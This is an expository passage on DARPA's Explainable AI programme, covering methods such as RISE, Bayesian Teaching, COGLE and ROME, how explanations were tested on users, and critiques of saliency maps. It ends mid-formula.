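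The wider EQUAS project, but not the paper, included users and an interface. EQUAS planned to turn active neurons into sentences such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". It could also highlight parts of the picture, show similar cases from the training data, and explain why it had rejected other answers. Raytheon BBN took these four kinds of explanation from the study of argument and teaching. The call probably had some influence on this combination, and perhaps on the new experiment on single predictions, but very little on the method of labelling neurons.

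### RISE and Guided Zoom

Berkeley's partners were Boston University, the University of Amsterdam and the software company Kitware. At Boston University, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) developed RISE, a way to draw a saliency map for any image network without access to its internals. In one example, a network wrongly detects a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map shows that it mistook a black sheep for a cow.

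RISE, short for "randomized input sampling for explanation", hides random parts of the picture and watches how the network's score changes:

1. Draw a coarse grid of 7 by 7 squares and switch each square on or off at random.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture, with soft edges, and shift it by a random amount. This is a mask.
3. Darken the parts of the picture where the mask is off, and record the network's score for the class in question.
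4. Repeat with thousands of masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another.
5. Give each pixel the average score of the pictures in which it stayed visible.

In symbols, the importance of pixel p is approximately:

S(p) = (1 / (N · E[M])) · Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(p)

N is the number of masks, and E[M] is the average share of the picture that a mask leaves visible, here one half. I ⊙ Mᵢ is the picture under the i-th mask, and f is the network's score for it. Mᵢ(p) is 1 if pixel p is visible and 0 if it is hidden.

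Suppose there are only four masks, with scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A pixel on the sheep's head is visible under the first two masks, so its importance is (0.9 + 0.7) ÷ (4 × 0.5) = 0.8. A pixel in the grass is visible under the first and last masks, so its importance is (0.9 + 0.1) ÷ (4 × 0.5) = 0.5.

RISE closely resembles LIME, DARPA's own example of model induction, but it averages over masks made without regard to the picture's contents, instead of using patches and a fitted formula as LIME does. Petsiuk and colleagues thought LIME's patches often failed to capture the right regions.

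To check this they needed a test of faithfulness, and they proposed two. In the deletion test, a program removes pixels in order of importance and tracks the network's score. If the map is right, the score should collapse quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. In the insertion test, the program starts with a blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is good. For a widely used network called ResNet-50, the results were:

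| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals | 0.123 | 0.677 |

Neither test is perfect, because a picture with parts missing is unlike anything the network saw in training. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region on a plain background can lead a network to report a balloon. They therefore blurred the background in the insertion test, but still replaced pixels with a constant colour in the deletion test. The method is also slow, since one map takes thousands of runs, and some maps are noisy.

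Petsiuk and colleagues argued for keeping people out of the evaluation because a network may recognise a car by the road beneath it, and a person who expects the explanation to point at the car would then mark a correct map as wrong. DARPA's framework had no separate measure of faithfulness, but the call let teams propose their own measures, and this DARPA-funded team supplied one.

The RISE paper acknowledges partial support from the XAI programme. Its opening also echoes DARPA's list of what users should know, such as when to trust a system and when to correct it. This is weak evidence of influence, since borrowing a funder's vocabulary is easy. The paper contains no analyst, no task and no interface beyond the map itself, and its pictures come from standard public datasets. After the programme ended, the survey *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) still described RISE among the methods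 for explaining image models.

*Guided Zoom* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2018), from an overlapping group, uses saliency maps to make a network more accurate. Image networks often rank the right answer second or third. On a standard set of photographs of 120 dog breeds, the network's first choice was right 86.9 per cent of the time, but the right breed was among its first five choices 98.9 per cent of the time. *Guided Zoom* tries to recover some of these near misses by checking whether each choice rested on good evidence.

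They first collected examples of good reasons for a classification. For every training picture that the network classified correctly, they used an existing method other than RISE to draw a saliency map, then cut out a small patch around the map's peak. They blacked out the peak and repeated the process up to two more times to find the next most important patches. For a bird, this might yield the head, then the tail, then a wing. They then trained a second network to name the species from these patches alone.

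For a new picture, the first network outputs its top three or five classes. For each class, Guided Zoom finds the patches that most support it and classifies them with the second network. If the patch behind "yellow-throated vireo" does not look much like a vireo, but the patch behind "yellow-breasted chat" does look like a chat, the chat can end up ranked above the vireo. The final score weights the first network's output at 0.4 and the patches at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, in order of importance.

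| Dataset | First network alone | With Guided Zoom, five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (200 species) | 82.3% | 85.4% |
| Dogs (120 breeds) | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Aircraft (100 variants) | 87.5% | 89.1% |

Guided Zoom improved accuracy, but it is hard to tell why. The method adds a second network that sees close-ups, and two networks often do better than one whether or not anybody checks their reasons. Bargal and colleagues also added the method to a stronger network that already examined several parts of each picture, and accuracy still rose, from 86.5 to 87.7 per cent on birds and from 89.9 to 90.7 per cent on aircraft. This suggests that close-ups alone do not account for the improvement, though adding a second network still could.

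Bargal and colleagues acknowledge support from both the XAI programme and IARPA. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a DARPA presentation of July 2021, Turek used Guided Zoom to show that explanation techniques can improve machine learning, giving slightly lower figures of 85.0, 88.3 and 88.9 per cent. DARPA had asked for explainable models that stayed accurate. Guided Zoom helped with accuracy but did little for explainability, since only another network uses its explanations. The wider Berkeley team worked on explanations for people, including written explanations of self-driving cars' behaviour.

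### Bayesian Teaching

Rutgers treated explanation as teaching. A good teacher who wants to convey an idea picks the examples most likely to lead this particular student to it. Bayesian Teaching turns this into a calculation, in which the "idea" is something true about an AI system, such as its decision on a certain photograph. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the general formula:

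P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) · P(x) ÷ Σ P_L(Θ | x′) · P(x′)

Θ is what the user should come to believe, and x is an explanation, such as a set of four training pictures. P_L(Θ | x) is the probability that a learner who sees x will arrive at Θ. P(x) is a starting preference among explanations, which can favour simple ones. Dividing by the sum over all available explanations, x′, makes the probabilities add up to 1. P_T(x | Θ) is the probability with which the teacher should choose x.

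Suppose a teacher has three possible sets of pictures and no starting preference among them. A learner would reach the right belief with probability 0.9 after seeing the first set, 0.45 after the second and 0.15 after the third. The teacher should divide each of these by their sum, 1.5, and choose the sets with the resulting probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A teacher who only wants the best explanation can skip the division and take the first set.

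In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) applied Bayesian Teaching to ResNet-50. In one example, the network labels a photograph of a barn "flagpole". A person who sees only the photograph will probably expect the label to be "barn", because that is what they would choose. The method therefore searches the training data for two pictures of barns and two of flagpoles that would lead a learner to the network's answer. It also adds saliency maps, which here show that the network gave more weight to the weathervane than to the building.

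The program cannot test thousands of picture sets on a real person, so it needs a stand-in. Yang, Vong and colleagues used ResNet-50 itself, replacing its last layer with one that can learn from a few examples. They justified this choice by noting that ResNet-50 matches human labels well. But it is an odd model of a human learner, because it is nearly identical to the network the person is trying to understand. An explanation that works for the stand-in may fail for someone who sees the pictures differently, which is one reason Rutgers also ran trials with people.

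The same theory connects Rutgers's work with Boston University's. If the explanations on offer are masks over a picture, and the stand-in for the learner is the network itself, then the teacher's average mask has this value at pixel p:

Σ f(I ⊙ m) · m(p) · P(m) ÷ Σ f(I ⊙ m) · P(m)

RISE has the same numerator but divides it by E[M] instead. Neither divisor depends on the pixel, so the two maps differ only in overall brightness. Yang, Vong and colleagues noticed this equivalence and used it to produce their saliency maps. It also shows that RISE in effect assumes a user who sees pictures exactly as the network does, because it uses the network's own score to decide which pixels matter. Yang, Folke and Shafto argue that every explanation method contains a model of its user, usually unstated, and that researchers should state it so that they can test it.

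Bayesian Teaching closely fits DARPA's framework. It counts an explanation as good if it leads the user to predict correctly what the system will do, which was one of DARPA's tests of a user's mental model. Shafto had already studied how people teach and learn from examples, in work that *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021) cites, and Gunning and Aha wrote that Rutgers was "extending" Bayesian Teaching to explain AI. Shafto and Yang presented that extension at a workshop in December 2017, seven months after the programme began. DARPA seems to have found a group whose theory already suited the call and paid it to apply that theory to neural networks.

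Like DARPA's framework, the method can reward an explanation that gives the wrong reason. The barn pictures might convince a user that the network confuses tall thin objects with flagpoles, when it is responding to the colour of the sky. The user would still predict the network's answers correctly as long as the two features occurred together.

Military needs appear mainly in the choice of examples. Rutgers first tested its method on ordinary images, text and films. It later worked with GE Healthcare on chest X-rays, using the method to explain a network's diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing similar X-rays with and without the condition. Turek noted in his presentation that a collapsed lung is a common battlefield injury.

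### COGLE, an explainer for simulated drones

PARC, a research company in Palo Alto, led COGLE (short for "common ground learning and explanation"), the project that followed the call most closely. COGLE explains the behaviour of a simulated drone to the people who decide what it should do next. The drone delivers supplies to field units in mountainous areas, according to *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022). PARC's partners included Carnegie Mellon, the universities of Edinburgh and Michigan, and the Army Cyber Institute at West Point.

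The difficulty with such a drone is that its neural network produces a long series of small control decisions, and none of them corresponds to anything a person would call a reason. COGLE puts two further layers between the network and the user, as Gunning and Aha describe:

- The learning layer consists of neural networks that find patterns in the drone's situations and actions. It combines these patterns into a hierarchy of simpler policies that match what the drone has learned to do.
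- The cognitive layer translates the patterns into symbols that people can use. It relies on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking that John Anderson, a member of the team, had developed at Carnegie Mellon long before the programme.
- The explanation layer presents the result to the user. One display traces the mission on a map and divides the flight path into segments that can each have an explanation. Another lets the user examine what the drone is good at and predict how it will do on a mission.

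The drone's knowledge of its task also has levels, from actions with long-range effects down to local ones. In a hypothetical delivery, the top level might be "go round the mountain because the pass is too high", and a lower one "turn left at the river". An operator deciding whether to send the drone again would mostly want the top level.

"Common ground" refers to a shared vocabulary. An explanation is useless if the user and the system use "too high" differently, so COGLE includes a process for establishing shared terms as it learns and explains. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) connects this with an argument by Doshi-Velez and others that, for an AI system to explain itself in human terms, somebody must list those terms and give the system examples from which to learn them. This is a drawback of the approach, because a vocabulary for mountain flights will not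 help much with another task.

Most of COGLE's visible features match something in DARPA's call. Its map divides the flight at about the level of the decisions DARPA wanted explained, and its displays for reviewing performance and judging risk suit the operator DARPA described. PARC also used ArduPilot, the flight simulator that appears in DARPA's slides, and planned to have drone operators and analysts evaluate the system. The scientific ideas, especially ACT-R, came from elsewhere, but it is hard to see why anyone would have combined them into this particular system without the call.

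COGLE is harder to reuse than RISE because it depends on a simulator, a model of the task, a vocabulary and a set of displays that PARC designed around one kind of mission. RISE needs only pictures and scores, so a researcher can run it on a new image network in an afternoon.

### The Explainable AI Toolkit

The teams had to deliver a library of machine-learning and interface modules that others could use to build explainable systems, according to DARPA's web page for the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. DARPA expected the library to need further work before military or commercial users adopted it.

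The Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK) grew out of this requirement. Hu, Tunison and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *XAITK* as a separate, DARPA-sponsored effort that builds on the programme's results. Their co-author Anthony Hoogs of Kitware had been on the Berkeley team since 2017, so the toolkit came partly from inside the programme.

XAITK became narrower than the "plug-and-play" architecture DARPA had hoped for in the call. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes it as a platform for saliency algorithms, currently focused on computer vision, and the company now supplies it to a Pentagon programme for testing AI. Saliency methods such as RISE are easy to package this way because they all take a picture and a model and return a map, so a programmer can replace one with another without changing the rest of the software. COGLE's cognitive layer and the four-part arguments in EQUAS can't be swapped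 so easily.

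## How DARPA tested explanations on people

DARPA relied on the Naval Research Laboratory to evaluate the programme's explanations and on a psychology team to work out what to measure. The Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida led the team, which included Robert Hoffman of the institute, Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University and Gary Klein of the company MacroCognition. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, first reviewed the research on what makes a good explanation.

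### The psychology team's measures

The team described explanation as a sequence in which initial instruction gives users a rough mental model of an AI system, explanations refine it, and the better mental model leads to better performance and more appropriate trust. The team admits in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) that this sequence is deficient as a psychological theory, but it shows evaluators where to take measurements.

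| Measure | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Users rate seven statements from 1 to 5 | "This explanation of how the tool works has sufficient detail" |
| Mental model | Users do tasks that reveal their understanding | Predict the AI's next output, say how confident you are, and explain why |
| Curiosity | Users tick their reasons for requesting an explanation | "I want to understand what the AI will do next" |
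| Trust | Users rate eight statements from 1 to 5 | "I am wary of the tool" |
| Performance | Researchers record how well user and AI do the job together | The number of trials a user needs to reach a set standard |

The team distinguished satisfaction from what it called "goodness". Users rate their satisfaction after working with a system, whereas independent researchers judge goodness from a checklist, without doing the task. *Conceptual Model and Measurement Issues for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, 2019) listed fidelity among the criteria for goodness in the research literature, but the published checklist has no item for it. The closest item is whether the explanation shows how accurate or reliable the software is.

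The team recommended using more than one test of a user's mental model, because different tests can give different results. In one study it cited, people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behaviour. In another, people ran a simulated industrial process well without understanding it. The team also conceded that people may say they are satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

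These measures, like those in DARPA's call, have no pass marks. The team argues that thresholds depend on the application, since a success rate below 90 per cent would be worrying in a carpal tunnel surgeon but 90 per cent would be miraculous in a spinal surgeon. The development teams could therefore report whether explanations raised a score, but had no standard for deciding whether the score was high enough.

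### Four conditions and 12,700 participants

With the psychology team's help, the Naval Research Laboratory wrote a template for the first evaluations, which took place in autumn 2018. Gunning and Aha list four conditions:

- With explanation: users work with a system that explains every decision.
- Without explanation: users work with the same system but see no explanations.
- Partial explanation: users see only some parts of the explanations.
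- Baseline: users work with a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

The partial condition shows which parts of an explanation matter, and the baseline can show whether a team gave up accuracy to make its system explainable.

In DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016), the agency accepted small pilot studies at the start but wanted larger samples later.

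By July 2021 the programme's studies had involved about 12,700 participants, according to Turek. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through the experiments alone, for example on Amazon's crowd-work site Mechanical Turk. Unsupervised trials are cheap, but they make it hard to recruit intelligence analysts or drone operators, or to find out why a participant misunderstood something.

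Turek's presentation also gives DARPA's official lessons from these studies. The most important is that explanations improve performance only if the task is difficult enough, because they can add little when people already do the task well. A second lesson is that the mental effort of reading explanations can make performance worse. Designers therefore have to find tasks that are hard enough to need explanations but leave users enough time and attention to read them.

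DARPA also concluded that explanations help more when the AI is wrong and are particularly valuable in unusual cases. Measurements can change over time, so a single test may mislead. At Berkeley, people who could give written advice to a self-driving car trusted it significantly more than people who only received explanations. Finally, users prefer systems that explain their decisions, though this is the weakest lesson because people may like explanations that do not help them. Turek gives no effect sizes for these lessons, so the strength of the evidence is better judged from the individual studies.

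### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people at Oregon State University. The study excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, but 78 per cent of participants had played strategy games for at least ten hours.

The researchers built a simple game in which an AI agent controls a tank with an object in each of the four quadrants around it. Each turn, the tank must attack one of these objects. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points if it or its friends are damaged.

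Such an agent normally estimates a single number for each possible action, the total score it can expect in future if it takes that action, and picks the action with the highest number. The number does not show what the agent hopes to gain or fears to lose. Reward decomposition splits it into parts:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Here, s is the situation, a is the action, and Q is the expected future score. Each part of Q covers one type of reward, such as damage to enemy forts or damage to friendly forts, and has its own neural network. The interface shows the parts as bars.

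Suppose the agent predicts that attacking the first quadrant will earn 130 points for damage to enemies and lose 20 for damage to friends, while attacking the second will earn 150 and lose 70. It attacks the first because the total is 110, compared with 80 for the second. The totals show only which option the agent rates higher, while the bars show that it gave up 20 points for damage to enemies to avoid losing another 50 for damage to friends.

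The bars are faithful in that they show the numbers the agent adds up to make its choice, but they do not show how each network arrived at its number. The saliency maps partly show this. To make them, the researchers changed one property of an object at a time, for instance by turning a friend into an enemy or altering its health by 30 per cent, and measured how much each bar changed.

One group of participants saw both kinds of explanation, one saw only the bars, one saw only the maps, and a control group saw neither. For each of the same 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end they wrote a description of how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

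People who saw both saliency maps and bars wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = .005). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below .05. Across all four groups, people who saw bars did better than people who didn't (p = .012). People who saw saliency maps also did better than people who didn't, but the difference was not significant (p = .086).

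The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent. Its estimates included heavy losses from attacking its own side in future, although it never did so when it had another option. The agent had learned these estimates while it was still making random moves, some of which hit its own side, and they stayed pessimistic after the random moves stopped. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed the flaw, and all eight had seen the bars.

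The predictions were much less encouraging. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and on two of them no group did better than random guessing. On four others, at least 75 per cent of the control group predicted correctly, which left little room for explanations to help. On another three, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. These results fit DARPA's lessons about difficulty and effort. They also show how much the choice of measure matters, since the group with both explanations gave the best descriptions but also some of the worst predictions.

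In a later overview, *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*, the team of Dodge, Anderson and colleagues summed up the result as "no clear winner". They suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent picture of the game. They therefore built an agent for the game StarCraft II that plans by predicting future states, and showed users its plans as a branching tree. In a study of 22 people, those who saw the predictions made 48 comments that used the explanations to discuss the AI's reasoning, compared with 20 from those who saw an agent without predictions.

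Next, the team gave users a procedure for studying the explanations, adapted from the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s. Users say what they expect to happen, watch what happens, work out why, and write down what they have learned. Users who followed the procedure did significantly better at finding flaws in the AI's reasoning than users who had only the same explanations. They found more of the flaws, and a larger share of those they reported were real.

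Margaret Burnett, a senior member of the team, had tested explanations on users before the programme began, and Gunning cited that research in the 2016 call as an example to build on, so DARPA did not introduce this group to human trials. The army's review procedure is better evidence of DARPA's influence, because it closely matches the call's example of an operator who reviews a mission afterwards.

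### Radiologists and an AI that diagnoses collapsed lungs

Rutgers tested its explanations on people much closer to the expert users DARPA had in mind. For *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021), Folke, Yang and colleagues recruited seven radiology residents and one medical student to examine chest X-rays that a neural network had checked for a collapsed lung. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the network was wrong about half of them.

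In the first part of the study, participants diagnosed an X-ray themselves. They then saw four examples chosen by Bayesian Teaching, each with a saliency map. The network had diagnosed two of these correctly and two incorrectly. Participants also saw a saliency map for the original X-ray, then predicted the network's diagnosis.

On average, participants correctly predicted 6 of the network's 8 diagnoses, and nobody scored below 5. Someone who always expected the network to be right would have scored 4. Participants' predictions also tracked the network's answers after Folke and colleagues controlled for the participants' own diagnoses, so they were not just assuming that the network agreed with them.

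However, the saliency map nearly revealed the network's answer. The network estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a collapsed lung, then reports the condition if enough pixels have a high probability. The saliency map was a picture of these probabilities, so a participant who saw a large bright patch could guess that the network had reported a collapsed lung without knowing anything else about how it worked. This may also be why, as Turek reported, the radiologists predicted the algorithm's answers better than they diagnosed the condition.

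In the second part, participants saw the network's diagnosis and decided whether to certify the network for use on similar images. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where its diagnosis was right and 25 of the 64 where it was wrong. Their decisions seem to have depended mainly on whether they agreed with the diagnosis, so the difference may not mean that the explanations led to appropriate trust. A doctor who can recognise a collapsed lung could approve more right answers than wrong ones without any explanation.

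The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that explanations caused either result. It compared saliency maps alone with saliency maps plus examples, which were Rutgers's main contribution, and found no reliable difference in certification. However, eight participants are too few to show that the examples made no difference.

### Brittle agents and false mental models

Charles River Analytics found that the behavior of some AI systems has no sensible explanation. The company and its university partners trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player crosses a board while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed clever, sometimes heading for an enemy and turning away at the last moment. The team wanted to explain such moves by finding out what the agent would have done if, for instance, the enemy had been absent.

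The explanations made no sense, and the team first looked for a fault in its own software. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team then tested the agent by removing enemies, marking parts of the board as already visited, and moving the player. The agent's score fell sharply every time, even when the change made the game no harder. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations but had not learned a general rule for avoiding enemies.

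A satisfaction survey could easily have missed this result, because an explanation such as "it turned to avoid the enemy" would have sounded right to anyone watching the agent play. Follow-up experiments suggested that the training method and the variety of the training both mattered. After training on 10,000 variants of another game, one method handled 90 per cent of new variants and the method used for Amidar handled 80 per cent.

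An earlier trial shows that the survey measures can mislead. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had 18 people watch agents play the video game Amidar, with explanations for one group and none for the other. The explanations showed how well an agent was estimating its own future score, how much the situation differed from its training, and how it would play if the board changed. Acceptance was significantly higher with explanations, at 4.02 against 2.67 on a five-point scale. The paper's abstract says trust was significantly higher too, but the difference, 3.32 against 2.60, was not significant (p = .058). People with explanations were only slightly better at predicting how the agents would perform.

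These agents were so brittle that more trust in them would not clearly have been good. DARPA had asked for appropriate trust, but on most of the trust questions in this trial, a more favourable opinion received a higher score.

The team's final study was a much better test. The team's system, CAMEL (short for "causal models to explain learning"), describes a situation in terms a player would use, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map. It changes these features one at a time, records what the agent does, and builds a separate model of which features cause which actions. It can then generate an explanation for the user, such as that the agent attacked a certain place because of the number of enemies nearby.

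Many different changes would usually have altered an action, and the system has to choose which to mention. Druce and colleagues illustrate this with an example from philosophy. If flowers die because nobody watered them, they would have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, but people blame the gardener. The team had no general way to automate that judgement.

In the study, people with 50 to 100 hours' experience of StarCraft II defended a base with two groups of five marines. They could control both groups or hand one to an AI. The researchers had rigged the AI to fail under specific conditions, in about a third of the attacks. In one version, it failed if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

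Participants played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI after studying CAMEL's explanations. Their mental models and scores improved after the explanations, and the team found no significant improvement without the explanations. Participants became better at deciding when to use the AI, and many learned to lure enemies away from places where it failed.

The researchers had planted the faults, so they knew the right explanation in advance, and a wrong one seems unlikely to have helped people avoid such specific failures. But an experimenter also taught participants to use the interface, and participants had to read explanations aloud and reflect on them, so the study tested explanations together with coaching. Everyone also saw the explanations last, so practice may have contributed to the improvement.

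The coaching was included because people's false mental models of the AI had proved surprisingly persistent. Some people decided after a few failures that the AI was terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it on the grounds that no human would fail that way. Many described the AI as if it were a person, saying that it was "scared of the big enemies" or crediting it with elaborate tactics when it was only attacking whatever was nearest.

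### What happened to the common test problems

Each of these teams used its own test problem, although under the 2016 call the evaluator was to set common problems in the second phase. By 2019, Gunning and Aha described "challenge problems selected by the system developers and the XAI evaluator", without the word "common". That omission is a more important change than the developers' role in the selection, because DARPA had always expected the evaluator to consult the teams.

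The published studies suggest that the plan also changed. Rutgers used X-rays, while Oregon State and Charles River both used StarCraft II. Oregon State's participants looked for flaws in the reasoning of an AI that played by itself, while Charles River's fought alongside an AI and decided when to rely on it. The two StarCraft II teams also used different maps, agents and measures.

DARPA had allowed this variety from the start. It told applicants that their first-phase problems did not have to be related to defence, and that choosing a problem that would drive research mattered more than closely matching DARPA's own examples. By the second phase, the teams had spent 18 months building systems around their chosen problems. Moving them all to new ones would have been expensive, which is probably why the plan changed.

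The main drawback of not having a shared test problem was that DARPA could not rank the methods. Six correct predictions out of eight in the Rutgers study cannot be compared with Oregon State's results, because the tasks were not equally hard and the users had different expertise. With a shared problem, the evaluator could have shown reward bars to one group and CAMEL's explanations to another, using the same agent and the same questions.

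Using the evaluator's four conditions could have made the studies more alike even though they didn't share a common problem, but none of the three teams reported using all four. Oregon State tested full, partial and no explanations, but had no baseline system. Charles River compared the same people before and after explanations. Rutgers tested only full and partial explanations. Oregon State's comparison between groups is still sound, but its conclusion covers only one small game.

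Using different test problems had a benefit for DARPA, because teams could fit the tests to their methods. Rutgers could test its method on doctors, and Charles River could plant faults that suited its own. A single problem for all 11 teams would have made little sense, since some explained images and others explained game-playing agents. But DARPA had planned for this in its call for proposals, which asked for common problems within each of the two areas.

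### Can unfaithful explanations satisfy people?

The main criticism of testing explanations on people is that a false explanation can satisfy them. Saliency maps are the best-known example. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues published two "sanity checks" for these maps. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. A faithful map should change greatly in both cases.

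Maps from some methods, including guided backpropagation, barely changed. They looked persuasive because they traced the outlines of objects, much as a simple edge detector would. Other methods passed, including Grad-CAM and plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

Later researchers questioned how much these checks prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that some of the failures may have been due to the image tasks rather than the methods. If the object is the only thing in a picture, for example, quite different networks may all respond to its outline. Failing a check is therefore a reason to investigate a method. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder and colleagues, 2023) found that uninformative, noisy maps can easily score well because they change whenever the network does,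 so passing a check is weak evidence that a method's maps are faithful.

The checks apply less directly to Oregon State's maps and RISE, because both come from changes in the network's output. Such maps can still mislead people who take them too literally. Anderson and colleagues told participants that saliency maps were like where the AI's eyeballs fall. In a 2019 talk, however, Hoffman listed as one concern the idea that visualisations show what a machine "pays attention to".

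People can also find explanations helpful even when the explanations make their decisions worse. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes an experiment on matching conference papers with suitable reviewers, in which some participants saw highlights from popular explanation methods. Most of these participants thought the highlights helped, but the group made significantly worse decisions. The participants stood in for the experts who normally do this work, so the result may not apply to experts.

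Satisfaction was only one of DARPA's measures. The agency also asked for tests of prediction and task performance, and told applicants that an explanation did not have to persuade users that it was correct. These requirements are good evidence against the claim that DARPA confused satisfaction with understanding, but they are less convincing as a defence of the results. Oregon State found no consistent improvement in prediction, and in the Rutgers study the saliency map nearly revealed the answer. Charles River's final study is the strongest of the three on this point because its participants had to act on what they had learned about real faults.

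Even a faithful explanation can mislead. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) points out that explanation tools can highlight variables that have no statistical relationship with the outcome. For example, a model that detects fever might use room temperature to correct a thermometer that reads too high in warm rooms. A faithful explanation would mark room temperature as important, and a doctor might wrongly conclude that warm rooms are a sign of fever. Tests on users can catch this kind of mistake, which a test of faithfulness alone would miss.

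A direct test of the criticism would give one group true explanations and another group plausible false ones. If both groups reported the same satisfaction but only the first predicted the AI's behaviour well, the result would show the value of DARPA's wider set of measures. None of the three teams gave any group deliberately false explanations, and the evaluator's four conditions did not require one.

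## What lasted from the DARPA programme

The XAI programme ended in 2021. Its best-documented scientific legacy is the research of David Bau, then at MIT, who had helped develop Network Dissection, the method for labelling the units of an image network. Over five years, Bau and various co-authors went from labelling units to switching them off, and then to rewriting a network's weights, with each step a stricter test of whether they had found what caused the network's behaviour.

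### Switching units off in an image generator

Network Dissection can show that a unit responds to trees, but not that the network uses the unit to deal with trees. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) tested for such use in networks that make pictures. To build a generative adversarial network, or GAN, engineers train one network, the generator, to turn a list of random numbers into a convincing picture of, say, a church, and another to tell the generator's pictures from real photographs.

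Bau and colleagues first matched the generator's units with objects by measuring overlap, much as before. They then forced a set of units to zero, which should remove the trees if those units cause them, and forced the same units to a high value, which should add trees. The average causal effect is the difference between the two:

δ = E[s(xᵢ)] − E[s(xₐ)]

Here xᵢ is the picture with the units forced on, and xₐ is the picture with them forced off. The function s is 1 where a spot shows a tree and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over many spots and pictures. If 30 per cent of spots show a tree with the units on and 5 per cent with them off, the effect is 0.25, before an adjustment for how common trees are. A separate network labels the trees, so its mistakes affect the score.

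Objects tended to depend on several units, so the researchers searched for sets of units. Switching off 20 of the 512 units in one layer removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms. Tables and chairs only shrank, perhaps because the generator had learned that a conference room always has them. Switching on "door" units could add a door in a matching style to a building, but not to the sky or a tree. Bau and colleagues could not explain how later layers blocked doors in those places.

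The method could also repair a generator. In about ten minutes, a person could pick out 20 units that caused visible flaws. Switching them off improved a standard realism score from 43.16 to 27.14 (lower is better), while switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17.

In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), Bau and four co-authors edited a model's weights, which switching off a unit leaves unchanged. They treated one layer as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. A key might be the pattern for the top of a tower, and its value is what the layer draws there. If a user pasted a tree over a dome in one picture, the method adjusted the layer so that the generator also drew trees on other towers, while changing as little else as possible.

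One model that generated pictures of churches had learned to reproduce the watermarks on stock photographs. A sample of 1,000 of its pictures contained 90 visible watermarks. Switching off 30 of the model's units reduced that number to six, and switching off 60 reduced it to four but began to distort the churches. A single narrow edit to the model's weights removed all the visible watermarks.

### Locating and changing a fact in a language model

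Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took both kinds of intervention to language models. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a good model predicts "Seattle". To find where the model recalls this, they ran it three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt while the researchers record its internal activity.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", and the model will probably get the answer wrong.
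3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one piece of the recorded activity, at one word and one layer.

If one piece is enough to bring back "Seattle", it plays an important part in recalling the fact. Its indirect effect is:

IE = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, most of the effect came from the model's feed-forward modules, which process each word separately, and little from attention, which moves information between words.

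Meng and colleagues then tried to overwrite facts. Their editor, ROME (short for "rank-one model editing"), uses the same idea of keys and values as the image work. The key k* is the layer's typical activity when the model reads "Space Needle", and the value v* is an output that makes the model answer "Paris". ROME looks for new weights Ŵ that:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖, subject to Ŵk* = v*

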